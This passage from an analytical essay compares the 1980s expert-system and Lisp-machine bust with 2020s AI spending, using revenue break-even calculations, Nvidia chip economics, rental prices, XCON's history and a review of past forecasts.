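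The AI companies mostly sold tools, but the returns came from finished systems that took skilled people to build. Brown said Teknowledge's successes had needed Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI. McCune recalled chief executives who wanted to recoup their whole investment within a year, and sometimes within six months. Senator concludes that companies should choose a technology because they have a business problem, and thinks that at the height of the expert systems boom they often chose the technology first and then looked for a problem.

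The remaining demand was steady but small. A 1997 review cited by the National Research Council put the North American expert systems market at about $250 million, or about 70 per cent of all commercial AI sales. That implies a total of about $360 million, a little below the $389 million of software and services sold in 1987 and about a third lower after inflation, though the totals may not cover exactly the same products. A market of that size, long after Strategic Computing had ended, shows that some customers bought for reasons other than curiosity or subsidy, but they were too few to support the companies that had planned for a market of billions.

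### The money behind today's spending

Public research budgets like those of the 1980s are now a minor part of AI spending. The $320 billion in capital expenditure that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pledged for 2025 is more than 100 times the ten-year cost of Strategic Computing, even after adjusting for inflation. Senator's figure of more than $252 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024 mainly covers takeovers and purchases of shares in AI companies. Adding the two figures could count some money twice, because an AI developer may spend its investors' money on computing in the data centres that the four companies build.

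The big companies first paid for their data centres mostly out of profits from advertising, online shopping and software. Unlike DARPA in 1987, a company that pays from its own profits can decide for itself how long to wait for a return. Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office, spent much of his two years there defending its budget to his superiors. But a few people still make the decision, and if one of the four companies halved its pledge, the loss would be larger than any cut Schwartz could have made.

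Customers also supply some of the money, but at some of the best-known firms their share is smaller than customers' share was in the 1980s. Sales covered about 43% of OpenAI's spending in 2024, compared with about 80% of Symbolics' spending in fiscal 1987. Both companies were losing money, but OpenAI's sales were growing while Symbolics' were falling.

### What a year's spending has to earn

Whether $320 billion is too much depends on how much revenue the equipment brings in before it wears out or becomes obsolete. Suppose that the whole sum buys AI equipment that lasts five years, and that 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs. To get the money back, the owners need:

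yearly revenue = spending ÷ (margin × years) = $320bn ÷ (0.6 × 5) = about $107bn

That would return the money without any profit. If the owners also want 10 per cent a year on their investment, they must discount later revenue. At that rate, one dollar a year for five years is worth $3.79 today, not $5. Replacing the 5 in the formula with 3.79 raises the requirement to about $141 billion a year for five years.

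The table gives the yearly revenue needed, with the same 10 per cent return, for other assumptions.

| Life of the equipment | 60% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $214bn | $322bn |
| 5 years | $141bn | $211bn |
| 7 years | $110bn | $164bn |

The most optimistic of these answers is about a third of the most pessimistic, so a forecaster's choice to take chip life or margins from an AI company's own statements determines much of the result. Treating everything as short-lived equipment overstates the requirement, because buildings and power lines last far longer than chips. If a third of the money is spent on buildings that last 20 years, the $141 billion falls to about $115 billion. Some of the $320 billion is also unrelated to AI.

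Other adjustments raise the revenue required. The $141 billion is what the owners of the data centres must receive. If an AI developer rents the computing and spends half its revenue on rent, its customers must pay about $280 billion. The $141 billion also covers only one year's spending. If companies invested $320 billion every year, after five years they would have five sets of equipment in use and would need about $700 billion a year in revenue from that equipment.

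At $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT's standard subscription in 2023, $141 billion equals about 590 million year-long subscriptions. The $700 billion equals about 2.9 billion, more than a third of the people on Earth. Consumer subscriptions at that price will not cover this spending, so most of the money will have to come from businesses, advertising or higher prices. Some of it may never appear as AI revenue. For example, if better recommendations lead people to buy more from Amazon, the company earns a return on its chips through retail sales.

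### Debt and money that goes round

Warren and Gildea find that outside money, much of it debt, now funds the buildout, which makes the break-even harder to reach. A company that buys chips with its profits can accept a poor return on them, but a borrower has to make its payments whatever the chips earn. If companies borrowed $100 billion of the $320 billion at 6 per cent and repaid it in equal amounts over five years, they would owe lenders about $24 billion a year. After a disappointing year for AI revenue, borrowers might have to cut new spending to keep up their payments, which could quickly reduce orders for chips.

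Suppliers also invest in their customers. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales and the industry's total spending each rise by $10 billion, but no user has paid for anything. In effect, the chip maker has swapped chips for shares. If the chips cost $3 billion to make and the developer fails, the chip maker loses only that $3 billion, but investors may have valued the chip maker's shares as if the $10 billion in sales would recur every year.

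In the 1980s, DARPA paid Thinking Machines Corporation to improve its Connection Machine, a parallel computer with some 64,000 simple processors, and then placed at least 16 of the new model with other organisations. The navy and the missile defence programme paid for some of them. Because government agencies had both financed and bought the product, the sales were weak evidence that anyone else wanted one. The company later stopped making hardware. Sales between a company and its funder aren't always misleading, however. A supplier may invest in a customer because it can see the customer's orders growing.

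### Paying customers against spending ahead of income

The strongest evidence for lasting demand is that people pay for AI repeatedly. In 1985, the sale of an $80,000 tool counted in full on the day of purchase, even if the buyer soon stopped using it. A subscriber who loses interest can cancel within a month, so if AI were a passing fashion, subscription revenue would fall much sooner, and usage-based fees sooner still. Marcus Abramovitch relied on this argument when he bet that the AI companies' revenue would hold up. Warren and Gildea's estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 per cent of the yearly cost of the data centres in service also points to real use. The industry is charging for machines that are already running, whereas in 1987 Symbolics could not sell the machines it was equipped to make.

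Remmelt's side can reply that some of this revenue may come from investors. If the 143 per cent includes what developers pay to rent computing, it includes money that loss-making developers raised by selling shares. The estimate also covers data centres already open, and revenue would have to grow 64 per cent a year to pay for the planned ones. The 1980s industry grew faster than that until 1987, when its sales of software and services stalled. Two more years of rapid growth would pay for the planned data centres but would not show that growth would continue.

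The source of the growth is a better guide. Senator cites a survey in which 78 per cent of organisations already use AI. If all the others started and spent as much as the average user, revenue from organisations would rise by only about 28 per cent. Warren and Gildea's calculation requires revenue to reach 2.7 times its current level, so the average organisation would then have to spend about twice what the average user spends now. The industry can therefore no longer depend on first-time buyers, as Inference did. Its income now depends on whether existing customers move AI from trials into the systems that run their businesses. Feigenbaum's companies failed at that step, and the high failure rate that the MIT project found among generative AI pilots suggests that it is still difficult.

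## Specialised hardware: Lisp machines and today's chips

Lisp machines lost their market while they were still very good at running Lisp. Four years after the first maker went bankrupt, Withington wrote in *The Lisp Machine* (1991) that the machines still matched or beat the latest general-purpose workstations on Lisp programs. Withington worked at Symbolics and had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. A special-purpose machine is worth buying only while its extra speed justifies its higher price, so customers can sensibly switch while it is still faster.

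Today's AI chips are also special-purpose hardware, but they face a weaker form of the same threat because their makers have the huge sales that only general-purpose computers had in the 1980s. Overbuilding is the greater danger, and cheaper AI models could also reduce demand for the chips.

### What a Lisp machine did faster

A Lisp programmer can write "add a and b" without stating whether a and b are whole numbers, fractions or something else, so the computer has to check their types each time. Ordinary computers ran extra instructions to do this. A Lisp machine stored the type beside the data. In the original design, 4 bits of every 32-bit word gave the type and the other 28 held the contents, and the hardware could check the type with almost no delay. The checks also prevented errors. In Withington's example, a typical C program adding 2,147,483,647 to itself gave −2, while Lisp gave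 the correct answer.

Lisp machines saved a lot of memory and time on particular operations. Graylin and colleagues report that a short factorial program took 160 bits on the MIT laboratory's machine and 576 on the PDP-10, the next best computer for Lisp at the time. Symbolics co-founder Russell Noftsker claimed that passing a message between parts of a program took 3.5 microseconds on his machines and 1,000 on a conventional one. Whole programs spend only part of their time on such operations, so the machines' overall lead was much smaller.

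### How general-purpose computers caught up

Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp five times as fast as a workstation and costs twice as much, so it is clearly the better buy. Suppose also that workstations double in speed every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, and Lisp machines every 30 months. After five years, workstations are ten times as fast as they were and Lisp machines four times. The Lisp machine is still twice as fast as the workstation, but since it costs twice as much, it no longer offers more speed for the money. These speeds are invented, but they produce the situation Withington described, in which the special machine is faster but customers don't buy it.

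Lisp machines improved more slowly because few people bought them. Designing a processor costs about the same whether the maker sells a thousand or a million. If a design costs $20 million, a company that sells 2,000 machines must recover $10,000 per machine, while one that sells 200,000 needs only $100. Phillips estimates that Symbolics made 1,000 to 2,000 machines in its main line, the 3600. Withington adds that the small market kept Lisp machines a few generations behind the best chip technology, because the newest methods cost too much for so few sales.

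Symbolics spent twice the industry average on research in 1987, but it spread the money over monitors, laser printers and networking as well as processors. One of its engineers, David Moon, later said that other companies did these things better and more cheaply within a few years. When money ran short, the company's investors delayed or cut work on a single-chip Lisp processor that could have made a cheaper machine possible.

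### Symbolics against Sun

According to Phillips, the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in the six years to 1987, an average drop of about 19 per cent a year. At the lower price, the company would have needed to sell three and a half times as many machines to earn the same revenue. Other prices from the period vary by model and source.

| Machine | Date | Price | Source |
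|---|---|---|---|
| Early Lisp machines | About 1980 | $150,000 | Withington |
| Xerox 1185, a Lisp machine | 1985 | $9,995 | Phillips |
| Symbolics 3600 series | 1988 | $36,000 to $125,000 | Graylin and colleagues |
| Sun workstation | 1988 | From $14,000 | Graylin and colleagues |
| Lisp processor board for an Apple Macintosh | By 1991 | $10,000 | Withington |

Tom Knight, who helped design the original machine at MIT, told Phillips that the Symbolics computer was much better than Sun's but cost twice as much. At the 1988 prices, the cheapest Symbolics cost 2.6 times as much as the cheapest Sun.

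The $22,000 difference was small relative to a programmer's pay. Spread over four years, it came to $5,500 a year, or about 7 per cent of a salary of, say, $75,000. A machine that made its user 10 per cent more productive would have recovered the extra cost, and Noftsker claimed a tenfold gain for work in Lisp.

Once a program was finished, its users gained nothing from a computer that made debugging easy. A company with one programmer and 50 users needed 50 machines to run the program, and buying each user the cheapest Symbolics instead of the cheapest Sun would have cost an extra $1.1 million. Patrick Winston, who had directed the MIT laboratory, thought Symbolics was doomed from the start because it ignored this larger market of users. Symbolics had begun working with Intel on software to run finished Lisp programs on cheap computers, but its board cut the project in the mid-1980s.

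### Software that left Lisp

The software companies also removed the reason for owning a Lisp machine when Carnegie Group and others rewrote their tools in C, as customers had been asking them to, in what Tech Monitor called a "sudden rush". Phillips explains that most corporate computing departments tried to buy from only one or two hardware makers. An expert system was also most useful when it could draw on the company's existing databases, but few departments had anyone who could write the connecting software in Lisp.

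Once a tool ran in C, its buyer no longer needed a machine that ran Lisp fast. A Lisp machine's speed advantage could therefore suddenly become worthless to a customer, no matter how slowly rival chips were improving.

Xerox's experience suggests that price was only part of the problem. Its cheapest Lisp machine cost less in 1985 than a basic Sun did three years later, yet Xerox had to close its Lisp machine company in 1989. Symbolics had good software that might have survived the move to ordinary computers, but in the critical years from 1986 to 1988 customers had to buy its computer to get it. Phillips found that by 1999 an ordinary DEC computer could imitate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of Symbolics's own chips.

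### Who sells AI chips now

AI chips are built around multiplying large tables of numbers, the operation on which neural networks spend most of their time. The largest seller is Nvidia, whose chips began as graphics processors for video games. For the three months to 25 October 2026, it reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, up 110 per cent on the year before. At that rate, Nvidia takes four hours to match the 1986 revenue of all Lisp machine makers combined, or about twelve hours after adjusting for inflation.

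This is the opposite of the situation that ruined Symbolics. Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, about 15 times what customers spent on Lisp machines in all of 1986, adjusted for inflation. A general-purpose processor would have to catch up with a chip that has one of the largest development budgets in the industry. Ordinary computers can run small AI models, so some work may move to them. For the largest models, they look unlikely to displace specialised chips as they displaced Lisp machines.

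Phillips's thesis also gives reason not to treat all specialised hardware alike. In 1999 it listed graphics chips with Lisp machines and Cray supercomputers as specialised products that had found a niche. Knight told Phillips that radical changes in chip design were unlikely to come from companies making small improvements to general chips, and that a specialist that made such a leap could profit greatly. Graphics chips made such a leap when researchers began to train neural networks on them. The next one could come from another specialist and hurt Nvidia without hurting AI.

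Today's chips are becoming harder to fit into ordinary computing infrastructure, which weakens the contrast Senator draws with Lisp machines. In *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, Blackwood (2026) describes a shift from single chips to complete racks, whose output also depends on networking, memory, power and cooling. A data centre designed around these racks would be expensive to convert to other uses.

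### Chips the cloud companies design themselves

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips, but they are also among Nvidia's biggest customers. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products that quarter, 56 per cent of its data-centre sales.

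Cloud companies want an alternative to Nvidia's chips because Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making the product. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia chips that cost $2.5 billion to make. If it could design equivalent chips for $2 billion a year and have them made at the same cost, it would pay $4.5 billion in total. A company that buys only $1 billion of chips a year would pay $2.25 billion, more than twice its present bill. So only the largest buyers can gain, and even their chips may do less work than Nvidia's for each dollar of manufacturing.

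The large buyer in this example cuts its spending by 55 per cent and loses no computing power. If every big customer did the same, yearly spending on AI chips could fall by more than half, enough to count as an investment collapse, while AI use kept growing. Nvidia's margin could also fall without any customer leaving, because buyers with a credible alternative can bargain. The company forecasts a margin of 71 to 72 per cent for the next quarter.

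Texas Instruments bought a quarter of Lisp Machines Inc. in 1983, became unhappy with that company's manufacturing and decided to build the machines itself under licence. It then won an order for 400 of them from an MIT laboratory at prices that neither Lisp Machines Inc. nor Symbolics could match. Texas Instruments' AI and industrial automation business made a loss in 1987, as Tech Monitor reported, but the rest of the company could cover it. Google and Amazon could likewise afford to sell computing on their own chips cheaply for years.

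Nvidia's sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses rose 195 per cent in a year to $47.5 billion, while the figures imply that sales to its largest customers grew about 71 per cent. Few of the smaller buyers could afford to develop their own chip.

### What an old chip earns

Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over the years its owner expects to use it. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which depreciates by $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming the longer life raises reported profit, even though the chip is the same.

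Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks the big technology companies depreciate their hardware over too many years. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, depreciate some servers over four to six years, while Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

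Rental prices offer an outside check, and in 2026 they have mostly gone against Burry. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22 per cent in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Its successor, the H200, rented for $4.56, and the newer B200 for $6.75. By November the H100's rent had risen by nearly 60 per cent in a year, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報.

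The level of H100 rental prices is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for actual transactions in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised prices, from only 36 listings.

The difference matters to anyone trying to recover the cost of a chip. The table is for a hypothetical owner who paid $40,000 for a chip, rents it out 70 per cent of the time and keeps 60 per cent of the rent after running costs. The lowest rent is 37 per cent below the October transaction price, a fall that undoes a 60 per cent rise.

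| Rent per hour | Rent received in a year | Left after running costs | Years to recover $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.28 | $20,100 | $12,100 | 3.3 |
| $2.74 | $16,800 | $10,100 | 4.0 |
| $1.72 | $10,500 | $6,300 | 6.3 |

At the autumn's rents, the chip pays for itself within the four to six years that companies assume, but at the previous year's rents it does not. Rajgopal also separates two questions that people often confuse: whether a company spreads a chip's cost over the right number of years, and whether buying the chip was worthwhile. A chip may last as long as the accounts assume and still earn less than its owner could have made by investing the money elsewhere.

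### Too many chips

Companies can overbuild even without a rival technology, by installing more computing than customers will pay for. Rents then fall, and nobody has a reason to order more chips, although the existing ones still work.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, said in August that the company's computing was "fully utilized" in every cloud it serves and that supply would stay short until at least January 2028, when its 2028 fiscal year ends. Nvidia has an interest in reporting strong demand, but rising rental prices for a four-year-old chip support her account.

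The shortage encourages large commitments. Nvidia's promised purchases from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. Its products cost about $29 billion to make that quarter, so if everything it has promised to buy goes into products, the purchases would cover more than three years of production at the present rate, or about a year and a half if sales keep growing by 20 per cent a quarter. Symbolics took the same kind of risk with its ten-year leases.

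New supply could also bring down rents on old chips quickly. If the B200 does four times as much work as the H100, nobody should pay more than a quarter of the B200's rent for an H100 when both are plentiful. At September's price, that would be $1.69 an hour, close to the bottom row of the table. Renters pay more now because they cannot get enough of the newer chips, and Duprey points out that the arrival of Nvidia's latest generation, Vera Rubin, may end the shortage.

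High chip rents may not be a sign of health. 星島日報 cites analysts who think the rise may reflect tighter credit. Companies that can no longer borrow to buy new chips may be renting old ones instead, in which case rents could rise just before orders fall. Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since their October high, although part of the fall followed the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

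### Cheaper models

Efficiency could cut demand for chips even if nobody overbuilds. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* compares 11 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with eight closed ones. At the same measured intelligence, the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost.

If all users switched to the cheaper model and did the same amount of work, their spending would fall by 80 per cent, but they would probably do more work. Spending would fall by 40 per cent if use rose threefold, stay the same if it rose fivefold, and grow by 60 per cent if it rose eightfold. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption.

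The chip market gives indirect support for the same effect in AI. Nvidia's sales doubled in a year and the rent on old chips rose, even as cheap models became widely available. If customers had mostly used the efficiency gains to save money, the extra chips should have pushed rents down. But some of the demand comes from developers training new models, and tight credit could explain part of the rise in rents. Ornn argues that open models directly support the value of older chips, because older chips can run them economically. Ornn runs a market in computing and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in renting old chips.

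Symbolics cut the price of its Lisp machines by 71 per cent in six years, but its product sales still fell by 45 per cent between 1986 and 1988, because few people needed to write large programs in Lisp at any price. AI models have many more possible uses, so lower prices are more likely to increase their use substantially. But use has to grow as fast as costs fall just to keep spending level, and the data centres now under construction will pay off only if use grows much faster than that.

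## What was promised and what the systems did

The most famous expert system of the 1980s worked well for years but needed a large staff to keep it accurate. One researcher later traced a set of commercial systems and found that most had fallen out of use within about five years. Since 2023, AI systems have improved faster than sceptics expected, but gains at the companies that buy them have been smaller and harder to measure.

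### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, so nearly every order was different. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 included about 90 of some 420 available components, and about one order in five lacked a necessary part. Technical editors checked the orders and drew layouts for the technicians who assembled the machines. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs.

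John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who warned of an AI winter), offered DEC a prototype in December 1978. He called the program R1, and DEC called it XCON. One of its rules took a disk drive that could connect to two controllers but had none yet, and connected it to both if two free controllers of the right type were available. XCON worked forward from the order in this way, firing about 1,000 rules on average.

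Haigh writes that the first release had 480 rules. The number comes from McDermott (1980), *R1*, a technical report that explains how he extracted them from DEC's experts. Of these, 96 determined when to start a subtask and 384 determined how to extend a partial layout. McDermott's conference paper of the same year gives 772 rules for the whole program, because it needed another 292 general rules to use the 480.

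| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Version that DEC tested |
| June 1980 | About 500 | Rewritten in a newer language |
| December 1980 | About 850 | In use at DEC's assembly plants in the US |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Handled all VAX-11 systems made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Hard to change |

McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that he guessed the 250-rule prototype had half the knowledge it needed, when it had a third. The prototype could already handle simple orders, and the other 500 rules dealt mostly with special cases.

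DEC tested XCON on its 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 orders, or 76 per cent, came out right the first time. McDermott corrected the rules, and people at DEC expected XCON soon to get at least 90 per cent of orders right. But from May to December 1980 the plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly into five types, and two of those, typing errors in the order and mistaken complaints, were not XCON's fault. XCON's rules or data were therefore at fault on about 24 per cent of orders, so it was still right only about 76 per cent of the time. The 50 test orders had covered a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and correcting the 12 mistakes did little for the rest.

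XCON improved with use. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, report that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and was 95 to 98 per cent accurate.

### What XCON saved and what it cost

Sources disagree about XCON's savings partly because one figure includes a second system. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from about 1987, gives $25 million a year for XCON, and the Middlesex notes give the same figure for 1986. Haigh reports DEC's boast that XCON "and a related system" saved more than $40 million a year. The related system was probably XSEL, which helped sales staff prepare orders before XCON checked them. Neither Time nor Middlesex gives a source for the $25 million, but only DEC could have calculated it.

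If XCON handled 80,000 orders in about seven years, it averaged about 11,000 a year, so a saving of $25 million a year comes to roughly $2,200 an order. An expert needed about an hour to check one of XCON's layouts. Even if drawing a layout by hand took a whole day, the editors' wages would account for only a small part of the $2,200. The rest must have come from faster delivery and fewer faulty orders, whose value depends on DEC's own assumptions. The saving was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

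Maintenance costs rose quickly. By December 1980, DEC had 12 people working on XCON. Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. DEC later set up a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

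By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, 1987). XCON still performed well, but it had become so hard to change that DEC was writing a successor in a new language.

The 59 technical staff that DEC had by 1989 maintained all its expert systems, not just XCON. If each cost $150,000 a year including overheads, the total was about $9 million, which would still have left DEC well ahead on savings of $25 million. But XCON was a poor guide to what other companies could expect. A company with equally complicated products and a tenth of the orders would have saved only $2.5 million and needed nearly as many staff, because the number of rules depends on the products, not the number of orders.

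### How many systems stayed in use

Time reported that IBM had 50 expert systems running and expected the number to double every year for the next few years. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. It avoided XCON's costs by building many small systems, often on personal computers.

In January 1990 Cutter Information Corp. estimated that the United States had several hundred medium to large expert systems doing important business tasks, and several thousand smaller ones doing more modest jobs, such as helping support staff find faults in equipment. Du Pont alone would have accounted for a large share of the smaller ones if it had reached its target.

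These numbers are small compared with the number of tools sold. VP-Expert, the most popular cheap shell, had sold about 60,000 copies. Even if 5,000 systems were working and all had been built with VP-Expert, that would be only one system for every 12 copies. Many copies went to schools, and others to people who only wanted to try the technology.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use. Companies usually publish an account of a system when it is new and working, so this count shows how many systems companies started using, but not how many lasted.

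*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) provides the best evidence on survival. Gill traced by telephone a subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of the systems fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If a third survived five years at a constant rate of loss, about 20 per cent of the remaining systems were lost each year. The companies that Phillips followed lost their independence at 5.6 per cent a year, so expert systems disappeared faster than the firms that sold the tools.

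The true survival rate was probably lower. Systems that failed before 1987 were not in the catalogue, and the owners of systems still running may have been easier to find. But companies replace ordinary software too. Without a survival rate for, say, payroll programs of the same age, Gill's result does not show that expert systems were unusually short-lived.

British companies seem to have used expert systems less. In a survey for the government's Alvey programme, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the projects in operation were "relatively simple in form and scope". They saw this partly as a strength, because simple projects could correct executives' misconceptions. A later survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that organisations in the United Kingdom used the technology very little, and often in routine roles.

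### Why the systems stalled

Getting rules out of experts was slow because experts did not realize how much they knew. DEC's experts told McDermott that he had all the knowledge he needed for two of XCON's subtasks, so he wrote those parts as ordinary programs. They were wrong, and he later replaced the programs with rules. The experts usually could not say what was missing until they saw XCON make a mistake. When Edward Feigenbaum asked the president of Fujitsu Laboratories, an enthusiast for expert systems, in 1987 what message to take back to Americans, the answer was "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge," according to the Computer History Museum transcript.

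Expert systems were brittle partly because of what their rules left out. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise*, explained that a typical system had knowledge for a single task but often none about the limits of that knowledge. XCON had a mild form of this problem. When an order lacked a part, XCON added it, as its builders intended, but the assembly plants built what they could from the incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest. XCON's layout was technically correct but useless to the assemblers, so McDermott's team had to add about 50 rules to let it also produce a layout without the missing parts.

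Expert systems did not learn from such mistakes. At DEC, a plant supervisor filled in a form, an engineer worked out what had gone wrong, and a programmer changed a rule. Paul Harmon told the museum's meeting that an unmaintained knowledge base would be out of date within a year or two.

Gill blames management more than technology. Most of the abandoned systems had met their technical and economic goals, but their owners gave them up because users did not accept them, developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organisation's priorities changed. Senator mostly blames the technology's limits, such as brittleness and the inability to learn.

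The two explanations overlap. Losing a developer matters much more for a program that needs half its rules changed by hand every year than for one that rarely changes. But user acceptance and company priorities have little to do with how a program works, so a better technology could have the same problems.

Rule-based systems survived best where the rules were already written down and did not have to be extracted from an expert. Harmon recalled that several expert system vendors later sold "business rules" tools, which put a company's written procedures and manuals into a form a computer can apply. Banks and government agencies were the main customers, and Wells Fargo at one time had about 300 people working on such rules.

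### Cyc

Douglas Lenat tried to fix brittleness with Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense. He estimated that encoding the everyday knowledge behind an encyclopedia would take 2,000 person-years. After that, Cyc was supposed to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

The original plan allowed about ten years from 1984, which would have needed an average of 200 people. In 1989 the project was expected to need five more years, so it still appeared to be on schedule for 1994. The delay became apparent only when the work was due to be finished. In 1999 the project was expected to need about ten more years, as long as the original plan had allowed for all the work, which moved the finish to around 2009. Kahneman's textbook team also made a badly wrong forecast, but its project had a clear end, a finished book, and it is much harder to say when a computer has enough common sense.

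Haigh writes that Lenat's grand vision for Cyc failed partly because it proved impossible to build a single consistent knowledge base. Cyc has nevertheless grown to 30 million rules, and its owner still licenses it. At the museum's meeting in 2018, Lenat said that the expert system companies should first have built expert systems to help people build expert systems.

### Drew McDermott's worst case

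Drew McDermott's 1984 scenario was set five years ahead, so 1989 is the fair date to judge it. The table also includes 1993, the usual date for the end of the AI winter.

| Part of the scenario | By the end of 1989 | By the end of 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | Partly. DARPA had dropped the vehicle but not the programme. | Partly. The programme had spent its $1 billion, and DARPA had turned to fast machines for scientific calculation. |
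| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan's government leaves computing | No. The project was still running. | Partly. It had ended without meeting all its goals. |
| Every start-up fails | No. Two of the 12 firms of the 1980s that Phillips followed had failed. | No. Three of the 12 had failed. |
| Big companies lose interest | No. IBM, DEC and Sun hoped expert systems would help them sell hardware. | Partly. Texas Instruments had dropped Lisp machines, and others had cut back. |
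| Nobody can get money for AI | No. Federal funding in 1988 was higher than in any earlier year. | Partly. Most financiers avoided firms with the AI label. |
| Researchers rename their projects | Partly. Some vendors avoided the AI label. | Largely yes. |

If "partly" counts as half, the scenario scores one out of six in 1989 and about three out of six in 1993. Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s the disaster "was taking place just as described", which is too strong for that date. McDermott got the direction right, but the decline took nearly twice as long as he described, and much of the scenario never happened. He had called the scenario unlikely, and it left out cheap general-purpose workstations, which did the most damage to the hardware companies.

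In 1989, two years after Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt, a forecaster using McDermott's list as a checklist would have concluded that there was no AI winter.

### Predictions since 2023

Recent predictions can be tested the same way. This sample is small and hand-picked, so it cannot give a success rate.

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Eden | Early 2023 | AI would not improve much without a new approach | Wrong |
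| Erich Grunewald | March 2023 | ChatGPT would be profitable within one to two years | Unclear, because OpenAI's overall loss includes the cost of new models |
| A researcher quoted by Remmelt | August 2024 | Existing techniques could not do reasoning and planning efficiently (80 per cent sure) | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Agents arrived, but few companies could show a gain that year |
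| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months | True of Anthropic itself by September 2026 |

The sceptics were wrong about what the systems would be able to do, though the developers were too optimistic about how soon other companies would benefit. Amodei's prediction is hard to score because it was about code in general. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that its model, Claude, had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September. But a company that builds coding models is the most likely place for the prediction to come true, just as DEC was an unusually good place for XCON.

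### Results that somebody can check

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. That growth over 20 months means doubling about every 4.2 months, and METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The newer tasks are harder, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable, but the trend is clearly upward.

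A 50 per cent success rate is much lower than most businesses would accept. Eden thought most valuable work needs more than 99 per cent. If a model makes errors at a constant rate as it works, one with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes, and one with a one-hour horizon on tasks of about 52 seconds. On this rough calculation, models have gone from meeting Eden's standard only on single steps to meeting it on short tasks, but they do not yet meet it on a day's work.

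Errors are easiest to tolerate in mathematics because a computer can catch them. A program checks every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean and rejects the proof if it has a gap. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

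Like Cyc, these projects turned human knowledge into statements that a computer can reason with. Lenat expected Cyc to take thousands of person-years, and he had no automatic way to tell whether a statement about everyday life was true. The mathematical agents could try thousands of steps and keep the ones that passed an automatic check. They also started from models that had learned mathematics from text, so nobody had to interview mathematicians and write down rules.

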